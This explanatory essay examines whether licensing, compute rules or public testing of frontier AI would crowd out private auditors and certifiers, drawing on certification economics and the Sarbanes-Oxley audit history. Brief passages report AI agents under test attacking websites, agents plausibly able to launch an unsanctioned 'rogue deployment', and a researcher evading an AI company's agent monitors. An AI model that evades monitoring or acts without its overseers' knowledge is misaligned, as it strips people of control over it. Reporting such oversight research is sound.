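# Whether licensing or compute rules for frontier AI could crowd out private auditors and certifiers

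## What do private AI auditors do, and what would licensing or compute rules change?

Private assurance providers are non-government bodies, both for-profit and non-profit, that evaluate, audit or certify AI systems or the companies that develop them. Much of their work on the most capable systems, known as frontier models, is voluntary. Developers give them access to catch faults early or to reassure customers. Governments have begun to add their own rules. Some proposals would require a company to obtain a licence before it trains or releases a model, and others would monitor or limit the computing power used for training. It is unclear whether such rules would displace private providers or create more work for them.

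Developers care because they may end up paying for two sets of checks, or find that a certificate they paid for no longer helps them win contracts. Buyers such as hospitals and banks care because they can rarely test a frontier model themselves and have to rely on someone else's assessment. Governments care because they have to hire people with the same scarce skills if private testers disappear.

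According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California's governor signed two laws in September 2026. One sets standards for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to verify AI developers or systems. The other creates a registry of evaluators. By then, the heads of leading AI companies had promised to accept outside evaluation, after AI agents under test attacked business and government websites.

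### One model, from training to sale

People in the field use "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" loosely, but what a public rule could displace depends on the differences between them. A hypothetical company, Larch, and its model, Heron, can serve as an example.

While Larch trains Heron, its engineers run their own tests and log how much computation they use. An outsider might check one of Larch's claims, such as the computation figure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper with authors from more than twenty organisations, calls this verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true.

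Before Larch releases Heron, it gives an outside laboratory access to the model. The laboratory tests, for example, whether Heron can break into computer systems or whether it deceives its users when a task gets hard. A test of what a model can do or how it behaves is called an evaluation. It produces a measurement, and somebody else still has to decide whether the result is acceptable. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already run such evaluations on some models before release.

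An auditor checks a company against a stated standard. If Larch's safety policy allows only a few named employees to copy Heron's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, an auditor reads the access logs, interviews staff and reports whether the company follows the policy. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing more strictly, as requiring deep and secure access to non-public information. They grade the confidence an audit can give using four "AI Assurance Levels". The first level is the peak of current practice, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. They found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access.

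Larch now wants to sell Heron to hospitals, whose managers will not read a long audit report, so it seeks certification. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), produced by a panel of academics, companies and non-profits, defines this as a process in which an independent body attests that an organisation, its staff, its systems or its products meet specified standards, typically by issuing a mark or label. Larch might seek a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside a company. A buyer should check the scope, since that certificate would cover how Larch manages AI and would show little about what Heron does on a ward.

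Accreditation is formal recognition by a separate body that an auditor or certifier is competent. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes it as an assessment of whether an organisation can test, inspect or certify competently, impartially and consistently. In Britain the national accreditation service, UKAS, does this. The hospital never deals with UKAS, but when it trusts the mark it also relies on UKAS's assessment of the certifier.

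The checking continues after the sale because Larch will keep changing Heron. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

### Who the providers are, and who pays them

The best-documented provider is METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. Its website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, apart from its leadership and policy team. Donors supply most of its money, and in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though the companies give it large amounts of free model use. It already receives some government money, through donations from the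 UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office, which enforces EU rules on the largest models.

METR's recent work goes beyond running benchmarks and required access that ordinary users don't have. For its first Frontier Risk Report, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. One METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors its agents, and disabled or evaded some of it with modest effort.

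Apollo Research, which specialises in AI systems that covertly pursue goals of their own, is financed differently. It began under a non-profit sponsor, but Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, because it doubted that a non-profit could meet growing demand. Investors led by the venture firm 50Y provided seed money, and philanthropists still support part of the research and governance work. In *About Apollo*, the company claims to have run evaluations for all the major laboratories in 2025. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a commercial product, Watcher, which monitors coding agents, and a new San Francisco office with three people and a target of more than ten by the end of the year.

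Other evaluators are closer to METR's model. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation that also tests models, reported securing over $30 million in commitments in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Its principal supporters include Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable money, lists a further $500,000 for evaluations that FAR.AI is developing for a consortium of the European AI Office. Founders Pledge argues that the Office has a legal mandate but lacks the capacity to fulfil it. In this case, a public rule has created private work that donors are paying for.

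The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) focuses on how audits should be run. AVERI's Miles Brundage was lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls for an accreditation programme for frontier auditors and an "auditor of auditors" similar to the US board that oversees company auditors. The paper asks AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund checks on audit quality.

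The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which ties assurance to insurance, has proposed an underwriting standard. Brundage and colleagues cite it as an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. Businesses that want cover would fund such a scheme, and they have a reason to pay only if the audit gets them better terms or a policy they couldn't otherwise get. Some insurers currently exclude AI-related harm altogether.

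Older firms bring a fee-for-service model from other industries. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product tester whose commercial arm is now UL Solutions, built its business on manufacturers who pay for a mark because customers avoid goods without one. The British Standards Institution (BSI) sells a service that tests a client's algorithms, models and datasets against technical standards. Accountancy firms have also taken an interest, and two people from Ernst & Young contributed to the Certification Working Group's report. In financial auditing, the audited company pays the auditor, which creates a well-known conflict of interest.

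A new rule would affect these sources of money differently. A donor-funded evaluator can work without customers as long as its donors think the work is needed, but some donors might stop thinking so once a state agency does it. Investors want a growing market. The Certification Working Group found that certifiers build schemes, tools and training only when they see a reasonable prospect of demand. A government could therefore stop a private scheme before it opens just by hinting that it will issue its own certificates, and statistics on closures would not include that scheme.

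### How large the trade is in Britain

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimates that 524 firms supply AI assurance in the UK, employing 12,572 people and generating £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of what firms produce, minus the goods and services they buy to produce it).

The total overstates the outside auditor's share because it includes 225 AI developers and 33 companies that adopt AI and assure it in-house. Without them, 266 firms remain, of which 182 are diversified businesses and 84 are specialists. The specialists contribute about £0.36 billion, and most of them are small. Their numbers have grown quickly, since an earlier government study found only 17. DSIT left out non-profits because they sell no commercial services, so a body like METR would not appear in the figures.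 The specialists' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, which suggests that much of the trade concerns everyday business uses of AI and only a little of it involves testing frontier models.

Projections for the UK's AI assurance market in 2035 differ by a factor of almost three. Frontier Economics projected £6.53 billion in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, assuming that growth continues at the pace of the previous five years even if many current barriers persist. A year later, DSIT projected over £18.8 billion if barriers to widespread AI adoption come down. From the 2024 base, the first projection requires growth of about 18% a year and the second about 30%. Both depend heavily on how fast businesses adopt AI, because demand for assurance follows demand for AI.

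The quality of AI assurance is harder to measure than the size of the market. DSIT found that no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of the existing certifications in AI assurance skills. It judged the market too immature for accreditation of whole firms and chose to start by building a profession, with a code of ethics, a skills framework and eventually a register of individuals. techUK's *One year on* reports that a consortium under BCS, the chartered institute for IT, has taken on that work. DSIT has also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. Any British licence for auditors would need an agreed test of competence, which the consortium has only started to develop.

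### Five public instruments

"Regulation" covers several quite different things that a government might do.

| Instrument | What the government does | Where private providers come in |
|---|---|---|
| Developer licence | Requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model | The agency may accept an outside audit as evidence, or do every check itself |
| Auditor licence | Requires an auditor to get permission or designation before its findings count in law | Those who qualify gain protected work; the rest keep only voluntary clients |
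| Mandatory standard | Sets requirements that developers or models must meet | The developer, an outsider or a state inspector has to check compliance |
| Government testing | Runs its own evaluations, by agreement or by compulsion | Private evaluators may become contractors, or face a free competitor |
| Compute rule | Attaches a duty or limit to chips, data centres or training computation | Outsiders could verify reported figures, but a cap could leave fewer models to test |

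The best-known call for licensing AI developers came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who asked Congress in 2023 for an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), an essay by a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects that a licence primarily excludes others, which protects its holder, and only secondarily imposes duties. The Commission itself distinguishes between licences and standards. A radio station needs a licence to broadcast, while a talking toy that emits a weak radio signal only has to meet technical criteria.

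President Trump signed an order in 2026 for voluntary government evaluation of frontier models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed a mild compute rule under which companies would report on advanced models and large computing clusters.

Licensing developers and licensing auditors can have opposite effects on the private audit market. Suppose ten companies build frontier models, four of them voluntarily buy outside audits, and eight firms compete for the work. If developers need a private audit to get a licence, the number of customers rises from four to ten, or somewhat fewer if some developers fail to get a licence. If the licensing agency does all the checking itself, the four voluntary customers may stop buying audits. An auditor licence affects the eight audit firms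 instead. If only three qualify, the other five lose any work that depends on legal recognition, even though demand for audits has not fallen. A government that required private audits for developer licences and also licensed auditors would therefore increase the number of audits while reducing the number of firms that could do them.

Small firms are most at risk from an auditor licence, because the cost of qualifying is no lower for them than for large firms. Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security* found 14 specialist providers in a related British market, cyber security for AI systems. They were typically small or very small, with a median UK headcount of 16.

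### What crowding out would look like

Crowding out happens when a public rule reduces private assurance. It can take the form of exit, where providers close or leave the market. For example, a state institute starts to test Heron for free, and the laboratory that used to sell Larch the same test shuts down.

Under absorption, the providers stay in business but only apply a standard that the government writes. Larch's certifier replaces its own demanding checklist with the official one and may well earn more. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when an assessment serves only to meet a legal requirement. If he is right, absorption could increase the amount of work while lowering its quality.

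Loss of signal affects buyers. Once every model on the market must hold the same certificate or its equivalent, the hospital learns nothing from Heron's certificate that it couldn't already tell from Heron being on sale. The certificate may still help by keeping the worst models off the market, but it no longer gives Larch a reason to exceed the minimum. A count of firms or revenue, such as DSIT's, would detect exit but could miss the other two entirely.

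A private certificate can avoid being crowded out if it requires more than the law does. CDEI, a British government unit, interviewed experts in fields from aerospace to medical devices for *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023). The unit expects that voluntary schemes could cover the same principles as a legal rule and go beyond its baseline. Whether anyone would pay for a stricter certificate depends on whether buyers care about the difference.

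## How could a government rule put private certifiers out of business?

A developer buys a certificate when it brings in more than it costs. A government rule can put a certifier out of business without banning private certification, if it makes customers trust uncertified models more or makes certificates more expensive to produce. Other rules give developers new reasons to buy certificates. Economists have modelled parts of this problem since the 1970s, but mostly for licensed professions and ordinary goods, so their results need some adapting before they apply to AI.

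### Why anyone pays for a certificate

Buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones offer a price based on the average. Sellers of better products then earn too little and may leave the market. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, treated certification as an alternative to leaving. The best sellers certify first, which lowers the average quality of the uncertified sellers' products. Buyers then offer them less, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to certify too.

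*The demand for and supply of assurance* (Klein, 2001) described the same demand with a small game. A buyer decides whether to trust a seller's promise. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does and the seller keeps his word, both get 1. If he cheats, she loses 1 and he gets W, so she stays away whenever she suspects W is greater than 1. Anything that reassures her is worth money to both of them. Klein lists many suppliers of reassurance, including brands, retailers and what he calls "knowers", who collect information about whether a promise is good. Some knowers sell to buyers, as *Consumer Reports* does. When the information is basic and easy to pass on, a knower may go broke trying to sell it to buyers, so it works for the sellers instead. Underwriters Laboratories does this, and a safety certificate for an AI model would probably have to be sold the same way.

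Klein's game can show how a public rule might drive certifiers out, though he didn't model one that does. Suppose W is 1.5, so the buyer wants reassurance. If the state imposes a fine of 1 for cheating, the seller gets only 0.5 from cheating and does better by keeping his word, so the buyer no longer needs a certificate for that promise. Someone still has to catch sellers who cheat, and auditors could be paid to do that.

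Klein himself concluded that governments should repeal quality and safety restrictions, because free enterprise supplies assurance well enough. He relies heavily on sellers' fear for their reputation, which works best where customers notice that a product has failed and can warn others, as with a garage or a microwave oven. His argument is weaker for the dangers that concern frontier evaluators. A hospital might never trace a rare error to Heron, the hypothetical model in the earlier example, and if somebody used Heron for a cyberattack, most of the victims would be people who had never bought it.

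### What economists found about licences and certificates

*Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (Leland 1979) found that a minimum quality standard can raise welfare in some markets where sellers know their quality and buyers don't, though it is generally not the best remedy. A standard can help where good quality costs little to provide, according to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist, which adds that Leland thought certification would probably do better than licensing. Leland also found that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high.

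Leland's case for standards depends on his assumptions about sellers' costs. Metzger's working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that the markets Leland modeled tend to deteriorate and that a minimum standard may or may not help. But when Metzger assumed that suppliers have decreasing opportunity costs (what they give up by staying in the trade), several of Leland's stronger conclusions no longer held, including the claim that buyers generally get too little quality.

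Shapiro (1986) compared licensing with certification in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*. In his model, a licence sets a minimum level of training for professionals, which makes them less likely to skimp on quality. A certificate shows customers how much training each professional has. Both tend to help customers who care a lot about quality, at the expense of those who don't. Licensing may raise total welfare when customers can't observe training, but when they can, it leaves some people worse off and nobody better off. Under certification, professionals may overtrain to impress customers, and the outcome can then be worse than under licensing or no rule at all.

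Both papers deal with licensed professions, so they fit an auditor licence more closely than a developer licence. Applied to developers, Shapiro's result suggests that if private certificates already let buyers see how much a company has invested in safety, a licence is hard to justify as protection for buyers. It also suggests that a fall in certification isn't always a loss. But neither paper considers harm to people outside the sale, and such harm is a large part of the case for licensing frontier developers.

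Leland and Shapiro also do not model the certifier as a business. Lizzeri (1999) focuses on it in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*. His certifier can discover a seller's true quality and then chooses how much to reveal. In a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it still captures a large share of the gains. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

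Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, point out that Lizzeri's monopoly result is narrower than it looks. In his model, the market is already efficient without certification, so certification only moves money between buyers and sellers. His certifier also can't charge different prices for different certificates. When Stahl and Strausz allowed such prices, full disclosure became the most profitable choice for a certifier paid by sellers.

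A developer licence can easily replace a certifier that reveals only a pass, because both give almost the same information. A certifier that publishes detailed findings is harder to replace.

### A worked example

Suppose buyers value a safe model at 100 and an unsafe one at 40, and 60% of models are safe. Buyers can't tell which are safe, so an unlabelled model sells for the average value, 76 (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40). A developer with a safe model can buy an accurate certificate for 12 and raise its price from 76 to 100, gaining 12 after the fee.

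The government introduces a licence that keeps half of the unsafe models off the market. Of the 80 models left, 60 are safe, and an unlabelled model sells for 85. A certificate adds 15 to that price, slightly more than it costs. If the licence instead removes three quarters of the unsafe models, the unlabelled price rises to 91.4 and the certificate adds only 8.6, which is less than it costs.

| Unsafe models removed by the licence | Price of an unlabelled model | Gain from a certificate | Gain minus the fee of 12 |
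|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 24 | 12 |
| Half | 85 | 15 | 3 |
| Five eighths | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Three quarters | 91.4 | 8.6 | −3.4 |
| All | 100 | 0 | −12 |

The gain equals the share of models on the market that are unsafe multiplied by 60, the difference in value between a safe and an unsafe model. It falls below the fee once that share drops under 20%. The licence can therefore let quite a few unsafe models through and still take away the certifier's customers, even though the certificate is as accurate as before. A certifier that can do the work for less than 8.6 could respond by cutting its price, but its profit would fall.

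The example assumes a fixed number of safe models. In *Strategic certification and provision of quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) instead let the seller choose quality. They found that a certifier strengthens the seller's incentive to provide quality, although quality stays below the level that full information would produce. If a licence ended certification, developers would lose that incentive to do better than the licence requires.

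Figures for American workers fit this pattern. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Does Occupational Licensing Affect U.S. Consumers and Workers?*, 29% of US workers needed a licence in 2008, while fewer than 3% held a voluntary certification. The center attributes the low certification rate to the dominance of licensing. That may be right, but the two percentages don't show how many workers would have sought certification if fewer jobs had required a licence.

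### Why certificates can survive a strict licence

Certification can survive the strict licence if safe developers are already certified. A certificate adds only 8.6 when nobody else certifies, but suppose all 60 safe developers hold certificates when the licence arrives. Buyers have learned that a model without one is unsafe, and they will pay only 40 for it. A safe developer that drops its certificate saves 12 but loses 60, so it keeps paying for certification.

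Both outcomes are stable, and in this example the tipping point is 20 certified developers out of the 60 safe ones. At that point, the uncertified group contains 40 safe models and 10 unsafe ones, its average value is 88, and the certificate is worth exactly its fee. If a few more developers certify, the uncertified price falls and the remaining safe developers certify too, but if a few drop out, that price rises and the others stop certifying. A certification trade with many customers could therefore survive a licence that would prevent a new one from starting. This matters for AI because its certification trade is still small.

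The certification market that survives may still leave safe developers worse off. Each keeps 88 after paying the fee, compared with 91.4 if nobody certified, but a developer that stopped certifying alone would keep even less. Shapiro's worry about excessive spending on signals applies here.

Certificates survive in this way only if sellers pay for them. As Stahl and Strausz explain, when a seller doesn't certify, buyers suspect that it has something to hide. But if the buyer decides whether to commission a test, the absence of a test is not evidence about the seller. This effect therefore would not protect private assurance that hospitals or banks buy for themselves from being displaced by a licence.

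Certificates can also remain worth buying because buyers dislike risk. The worked example values a gamble at its average, which few hospitals would do. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) adjusts the value of an AI investment for risk with the formula RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation (how widely results vary), and λ is the buyer's aversion to risk. With λ at 0.2, an unlabelled model under the strict licence is worth 87.2 to the buyer, down from 91.4. The certificate then adds 12.8 and pays for itself again. A slightly lower λ would reverse the result, so the quality of the licence alone can't predict whether a real certification market would survive.

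A certifier can also change its product. Guerra (2001), in *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency*, found that even a monopoly certifier can have a reason to publish ranked grades when buyers already have a rough estimate of quality. A licence would give buyers such an estimate, so the private certifier might stop selling a simple pass-fail certificate and start grading models above the legal minimum, which the two-level example doesn't allow for.

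### Public testers, scarce staff and closed models

A government can also take away a certifier's customers by testing models for free. If a public laboratory tests accurately and publishes the results, a developer that passes can charge 100 without buying a certificate. If the laboratory identifies only half of the unsafe models, buyers avoid those and value the rest at 85, as they did under the weaker licence. A private certificate keeps its value if the laboratory reports only to the developer, because buyers then know no more than before.

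One argument for a public tester is cost. *Public Policy and Property-Liability Insurance*, a paper on the solvency of insurers, gives this rationale for government monitoring, which it says could cost less than many private arrangements. The argument makes sense if ten hospitals would otherwise each commission a test of Heron, but it is less persuasive if Larch, Heron's developer, buys one certificate that all ten can use. The government would also need people to do the work. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford-led paper written soon after the October 2023 US executive order on AI, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues found no American agency well positioned or resourced to audit AI.

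A public laboratory that has a budget will compete with private ones for staff. METR would lose a fifth of its technical staff if five people left for a government institute. A certifier that keeps its staff may still have to pay them more. If higher salaries raise the fee in the example from 12 to 16, a certificate would cost more than it is worth even under the weaker licence, where it adds 15. Higher pay should draw more people into the field over several years, but a small firm may close before then.

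Rules on access could do as much damage. A developer licence might come with security conditions that limit who can examine a model's weights or internal records, leaving a private auditor with only an ordinary user's access. Suppose, in the original example, that such a rule removes no models from the market but makes the auditor pass half of the unsafe ones by mistake. The certificate is then less informative. If safe and unsafe developers apply equally, a certified model is worth 85 instead of 100 and sells for only 9 more than an unlabelled one, too little to cover the fee.

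An auditor licence affects the certifier's costs more directly. If qualifying costs a firm 60 a year, each audit costs another 8, and the fee is 12, a firm that does 30 audits a year spends 10 on each and makes a profit, while a firm that does ten spends 14 on each and loses money. The licence might make up for this by raising buyers' trust in the firms that qualify. But if it leaves only one firm, Lizzeri's monopoly problem returns, and buyers may learn only that an audit was passed, where competing firms would have told them more. Leland's warning about professions is also relevant, because established auditors who write the entry requirements have an interest in making them demanding.

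### Rules that create customers

Some public rules increase the demand for private work. The simplest is a legal duty to have an audit, as in financial reporting. The developer then weighs the fee against the whole value of being allowed to sell, rather than the extra price that a certificate earns. In the example, it would pay 12 even if buyers ignored the certificate. But such a developer has every reason to choose the cheapest auditor that the law accepts.

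Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that a developer facing a lawsuit is in a much stronger position if a licensed independent verification organisation has checked its system. A bill introduced in Ohio would give such a developer a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the other side proved otherwise. If that protection were worth 4 to a safe developer, it would raise the certificate's value under the strict licence from 8.6 to 12.6, just above the fee. But if courts accepted the developer licence itself as proof of care, the private certificate would add little protection.

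Hadfield and Freedman have a stake in this argument, since Freedman runs Fathom, which published their essay, and the essay recommends licensed private verifiers. Their reasoning about insurance is still useful. They argue that insurers can't price AI risk until the law makes clear who pays when a system causes harm, and that only a government can settle that. If they are right, insurers will create demand for private audits only after a public rule is in place.

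Tomei and colleagues show that insurers have changed their customers' behaviour in other markets. Owners of commercial property responded to rising premiums by installing new roofs and updating their valuations. Firms that want cyber insurance have had to improve their security. Neither case shows that insurers will pay outside auditors, since an insurer may prefer its own assessors.

AI is also harder to insure than a roof. Many businesses build their products on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Tomei and colleagues add that the models are opaque and liability law is unsettled, and conclude that a sound market still needs legal and scientific advances. Some insurers have begun to sell AI cover anyway. Insurance could plausibly create demand for audits, but for now the small private firms at risk from a new licence couldn't count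 on it to replace lost customers.

Procurement rules at large organisations may help sooner, because a single buyer can require a certificate without waiting for a court or an insurer. Suppose one buyer in twenty refuses uncertified models. Under the strict licence, a developer without a certificate sells to the other nineteen at 91.4 and earns an average of 86.9 per potential customer. A certified developer earns 100. The certificate is therefore worth 13.1, so a small group of strict buyers can keep certificates available for everyone. Audits suit this purpose because, as Tomei and colleagues note, an outsider can check a supplier's claims without making its technology public. A public agency could be one of these buyers, or could undo the effect by telling its purchasing staff to accept a licence without a certificate.

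### Does registration weaken independent evaluation?

Registration is lighter than licensing. Guha and colleagues describe it as close to ticking a box, so that a government knows what is happening and can respond when things go wrong, while a licence usually involves a review before permission. They acknowledge that the line between the two often blurs. They argue that even registration could leave governments knowing less, because much of what outsiders know about large models comes from researchers and from people who develop models openly. If registration burdens these people, they will do less of this work, and public understanding will grow more slowly.

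The argument is sound, but it concerns the burden of paperwork on researchers and open developers. That burden would hardly affect a commercial certifier whose client has a compliance department. Guha and colleagues also limit the warning to registration that is "poorly implemented". They say a well-designed register could help officials tell which model an incident report refers to and could require developers to describe their tests in a standard way. Both would make an outside auditor's job easier. They also warn that onerous registration would concentrate development in large organisations, which may be a bigger danger for auditors because it would leave them with fewer customers.

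Evidence from finance suggests that regulation can create more work for private auditors. Honigsberg (2019) used three alternating changes in US hedge fund regulation to compare how accurately funds reported their performance. Misreporting fell under regulation, and her analysis suggests that disclosure requirements led funds to hire an auditor or switch to a different one. Her summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Effects of Mandatory Disclosure Rules on Hedge Fund Governance*, describes these as registration requirements. Funds could also choose not to follow many of the governance rules, as long as they disclosed this.

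A light public rule therefore seems able to send business to private auditors. But hedge funds had an established audit profession and investors who could withdraw their money if they disliked what they read. AI developers have neither to the same degree. Switching auditors also moves work between firms without adding any. The study weakens the idea that registration naturally drives out independent checks, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint about unpaid researchers, who can't pass the cost on to a client.

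### Can private promises hold back public rules?

Self-regulation may also crowd out government rules. Hadfield and Freedman claim that it can reduce political support for binding rules by making companies look accountable when they aren't. In Egorov and Harstad's model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), when a regulator is present, a firm regulates itself to pre-empt public regulation, while activists start and continue boycotts to make public regulation more likely.

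Experiments suggest the tactic can work. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) gave voters, environmental activists and government officials information about voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on stricter government rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. But the participants were reacting to descriptions of programmes, and most people are more familiar with pollution than with the behaviour of an AI agent.

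*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* offers evidence less favourable to the claim. Its two studies found that when companies announce new practices, support for laws requiring those practices can increase, with effects that vary by political orientation. People may take a company's promise as a sign that the problem is real.

The condition that Malhotra and colleagues identified may be nearly met in AI, since the heads of the leading companies have promised to accept outside evaluation. California passed its two laws on evaluators anyway. In a Quinnipiac survey that Hadfield and Freedman themselves cite, nearly 70% of more than 1,500 American adults said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. Neither fact shows what would have happened without the companies' promises, but together they make it hard to argue that voluntary checks have ended the demand for law.

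If voluntary checks did delay legislation, private auditors would gain some time before facing a licence or a free public tester. They would also have to wait longer for the liability rules that could bring them insurers and cautious developers as customers.

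## What happened to private auditors when other industries were regulated?

Financial auditing is the best-studied case of private auditors coming under public control. American accounting firms reviewed one another's work until 2002, when Congress responded to the frauds at Enron and WorldCom by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Any firm that audits US public companies must now register with the board and accept regular inspections. The board also writes the standards for those audits. It is formally a private body, but Löhlein's survey of 47 studies, *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (2016), treats its inspections as government ones.

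In the terms used for AI, this was an auditor licence. The Act also created more work for auditors of public companies by requiring them to check their clients' internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, as well as the accounts. *Regulatory Spillovers in Common Audit Markets* (Duguay, Minnis and Sutherland, 2019) describes this as a sudden jump in demand for accountants.

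### Which audit firms left

*The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) reports that more than 600 auditors left the market for public-company audits after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), all with fewer than 100 clients registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Löhlein reports that almost half of the small audit firms left between 2002 and 2004.

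Read, Rama and Raghunandan (2004), in *Local and regional audit firms and the market for SEC audits*, reviewed every auditor resignation from 2000 to 2003 and interviewed partners. They found 47 local and regional firms that disclosed in 2002 or 2003 that they were giving up all SEC audits, up from eight in the two years before. (The study counts only firms whose decision appeared in a company's filings, which partly explains why the number is so far below 600.) The partners cited the stricter oversight they expected from the new board, more expensive liability insurance and closer scrutiny of listed companies. After Enron collapsed, insurers would probably have raised their prices even without a new law, so not every departure can be attributed to the Act.

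One of the studies that Löhlein reviews found that low-quality audit firms voluntarily gave up their public clients because complying with the rules cost them more than the work was worth.

Small firms that stayed in the market could do well. Accounting Today's *McDonough SOX no barrier for small firms* reports that the board's chairman told Congress that some small firms had gained public-company clients while the large ones cut back. He cited a study which found that the four biggest accounting firms lost a net 400 audit clients during 2004 and the next four gained 117. The chairman was defending his own board, but his figures are compatible with the exits, because hundreds of firms can leave a market while those that remain pick up clients, including clients the biggest firms no longer want.

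Audit firms left the market even as demand for their work rose. A frontier AI licence could have a harsher effect because the market is much smaller. No frontier evaluator has close to 100 frontier developers as clients, since there aren't that many developers, so every firm in the field is small by the standard DeFond and Lennox used. METR's first Frontier Risk Report covered four developers. There are also no larger rivals whose unwanted clients could give the surviving firms enough work.

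### Did the worse auditors leave?

Buyers have little reason to mind if a licence removes only bad auditors, and DeFond and Lennox concluded that this is roughly what happened. They found that the firms that left were more likely than those that stayed to have avoided the profession's own reviews or broken the board's rules. Leavers that had been reviewed or inspected also received more severe reports. Their former clients became more likely to receive a going-concern opinion, an auditor's warning that a company may not survive. Weak auditors tend to withhold that warning under pressure from the client, so DeFond and Lennox treated the change as a sign that the new auditors were better.

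Fargher, Jiang and Yu tried to confirm the result with different measures in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation* and could not. They looked at discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates and is therefore easy to manipulate, and at how likely clients were to correct their published accounts later. The small firms that left were no worse on either measure than the small firms that took over their clients.

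The disagreement is about what counts as a good audit. Avoiding reviews is a reasonable warning sign, but it also measures, almost directly, how much a firm dislikes being inspected. Firms that had avoided voluntary reviews would be expected to leave when inspection became compulsory, whatever the quality of their audits. The measures that Fargher and colleagues used are closer to what investors care about, which is whether the accounts were right. They are also noisy, because managers produce the accounts and auditors only limit how far managers can misstate them. Going-concern opinions are a problematic measure too, because the evidence on how they relate to inspections is mixed. Löhlein reports one study in which audit firms issued more of them after an inspection had found deficiencies, and another that found no link between inspection results and these opinions.

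The Act probably removed many firms that handled paperwork and reviews badly, but it is still unclear whether it removed the firms that did bad audits. The effect of licensing AI auditors would be even harder to judge, because AI evaluation has no equivalent of corrected accounts, which show years later who missed something. A small laboratory that is excellent at finding dangerous behaviour in models but poor at keeping records could easily fail a licensing inspection.

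### Auditors who leave one market can work in another

Audit firms that left the public-company market didn't necessarily close. Private companies, charities, hospitals and universities also buy audits, and the new board had no authority over those audits. Duguay and colleagues studied this unregulated market and found both a drawback and a benefit.

At first, there weren't enough accountants for both the new checks on internal controls and auditors' other work. Between 2003 and 2005, the share of private companies that gave their banks financial statements with an accountant's report fell by 6.3 percentage points, or about 12%. Many sent tax returns or their own unaudited figures instead.

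Duguay and colleagues could observe the audit fees of nonprofits. Among those that spent more than $500,000 in federal grants and therefore had to have an audit, they compared nonprofits whose auditor had started checking public companies' internal controls with those whose auditor hadn't. The two groups' fees had moved in parallel before. Afterwards, the first group's fees rose by an additional 5.4%, making their total increase at least double that of the second group. The effect was stronger for nonprofits whose financial year ended in December, when auditors are busiest, and that difference faded as more accountants entered the field. A shortage of staff is therefore the most convincing explanation for the additional increase.

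Over the following decade, the market split between firms that concentrated on public companies and firms that concentrated on nonprofits. Large firms with both kinds of client divided them between different offices. Based on the pattern in 2000, the researchers predicted that auditors specialising in public companies would have 16.4% of the nonprofit market in 2013, but the actual share was 6.1%. The number of auditors with at least five nonprofit clients rose from 54 to 68, and the standard measure of market concentration fell by more than half. The researchers raise the possibility that some of the new capacity came from firms that had given up public-company work.

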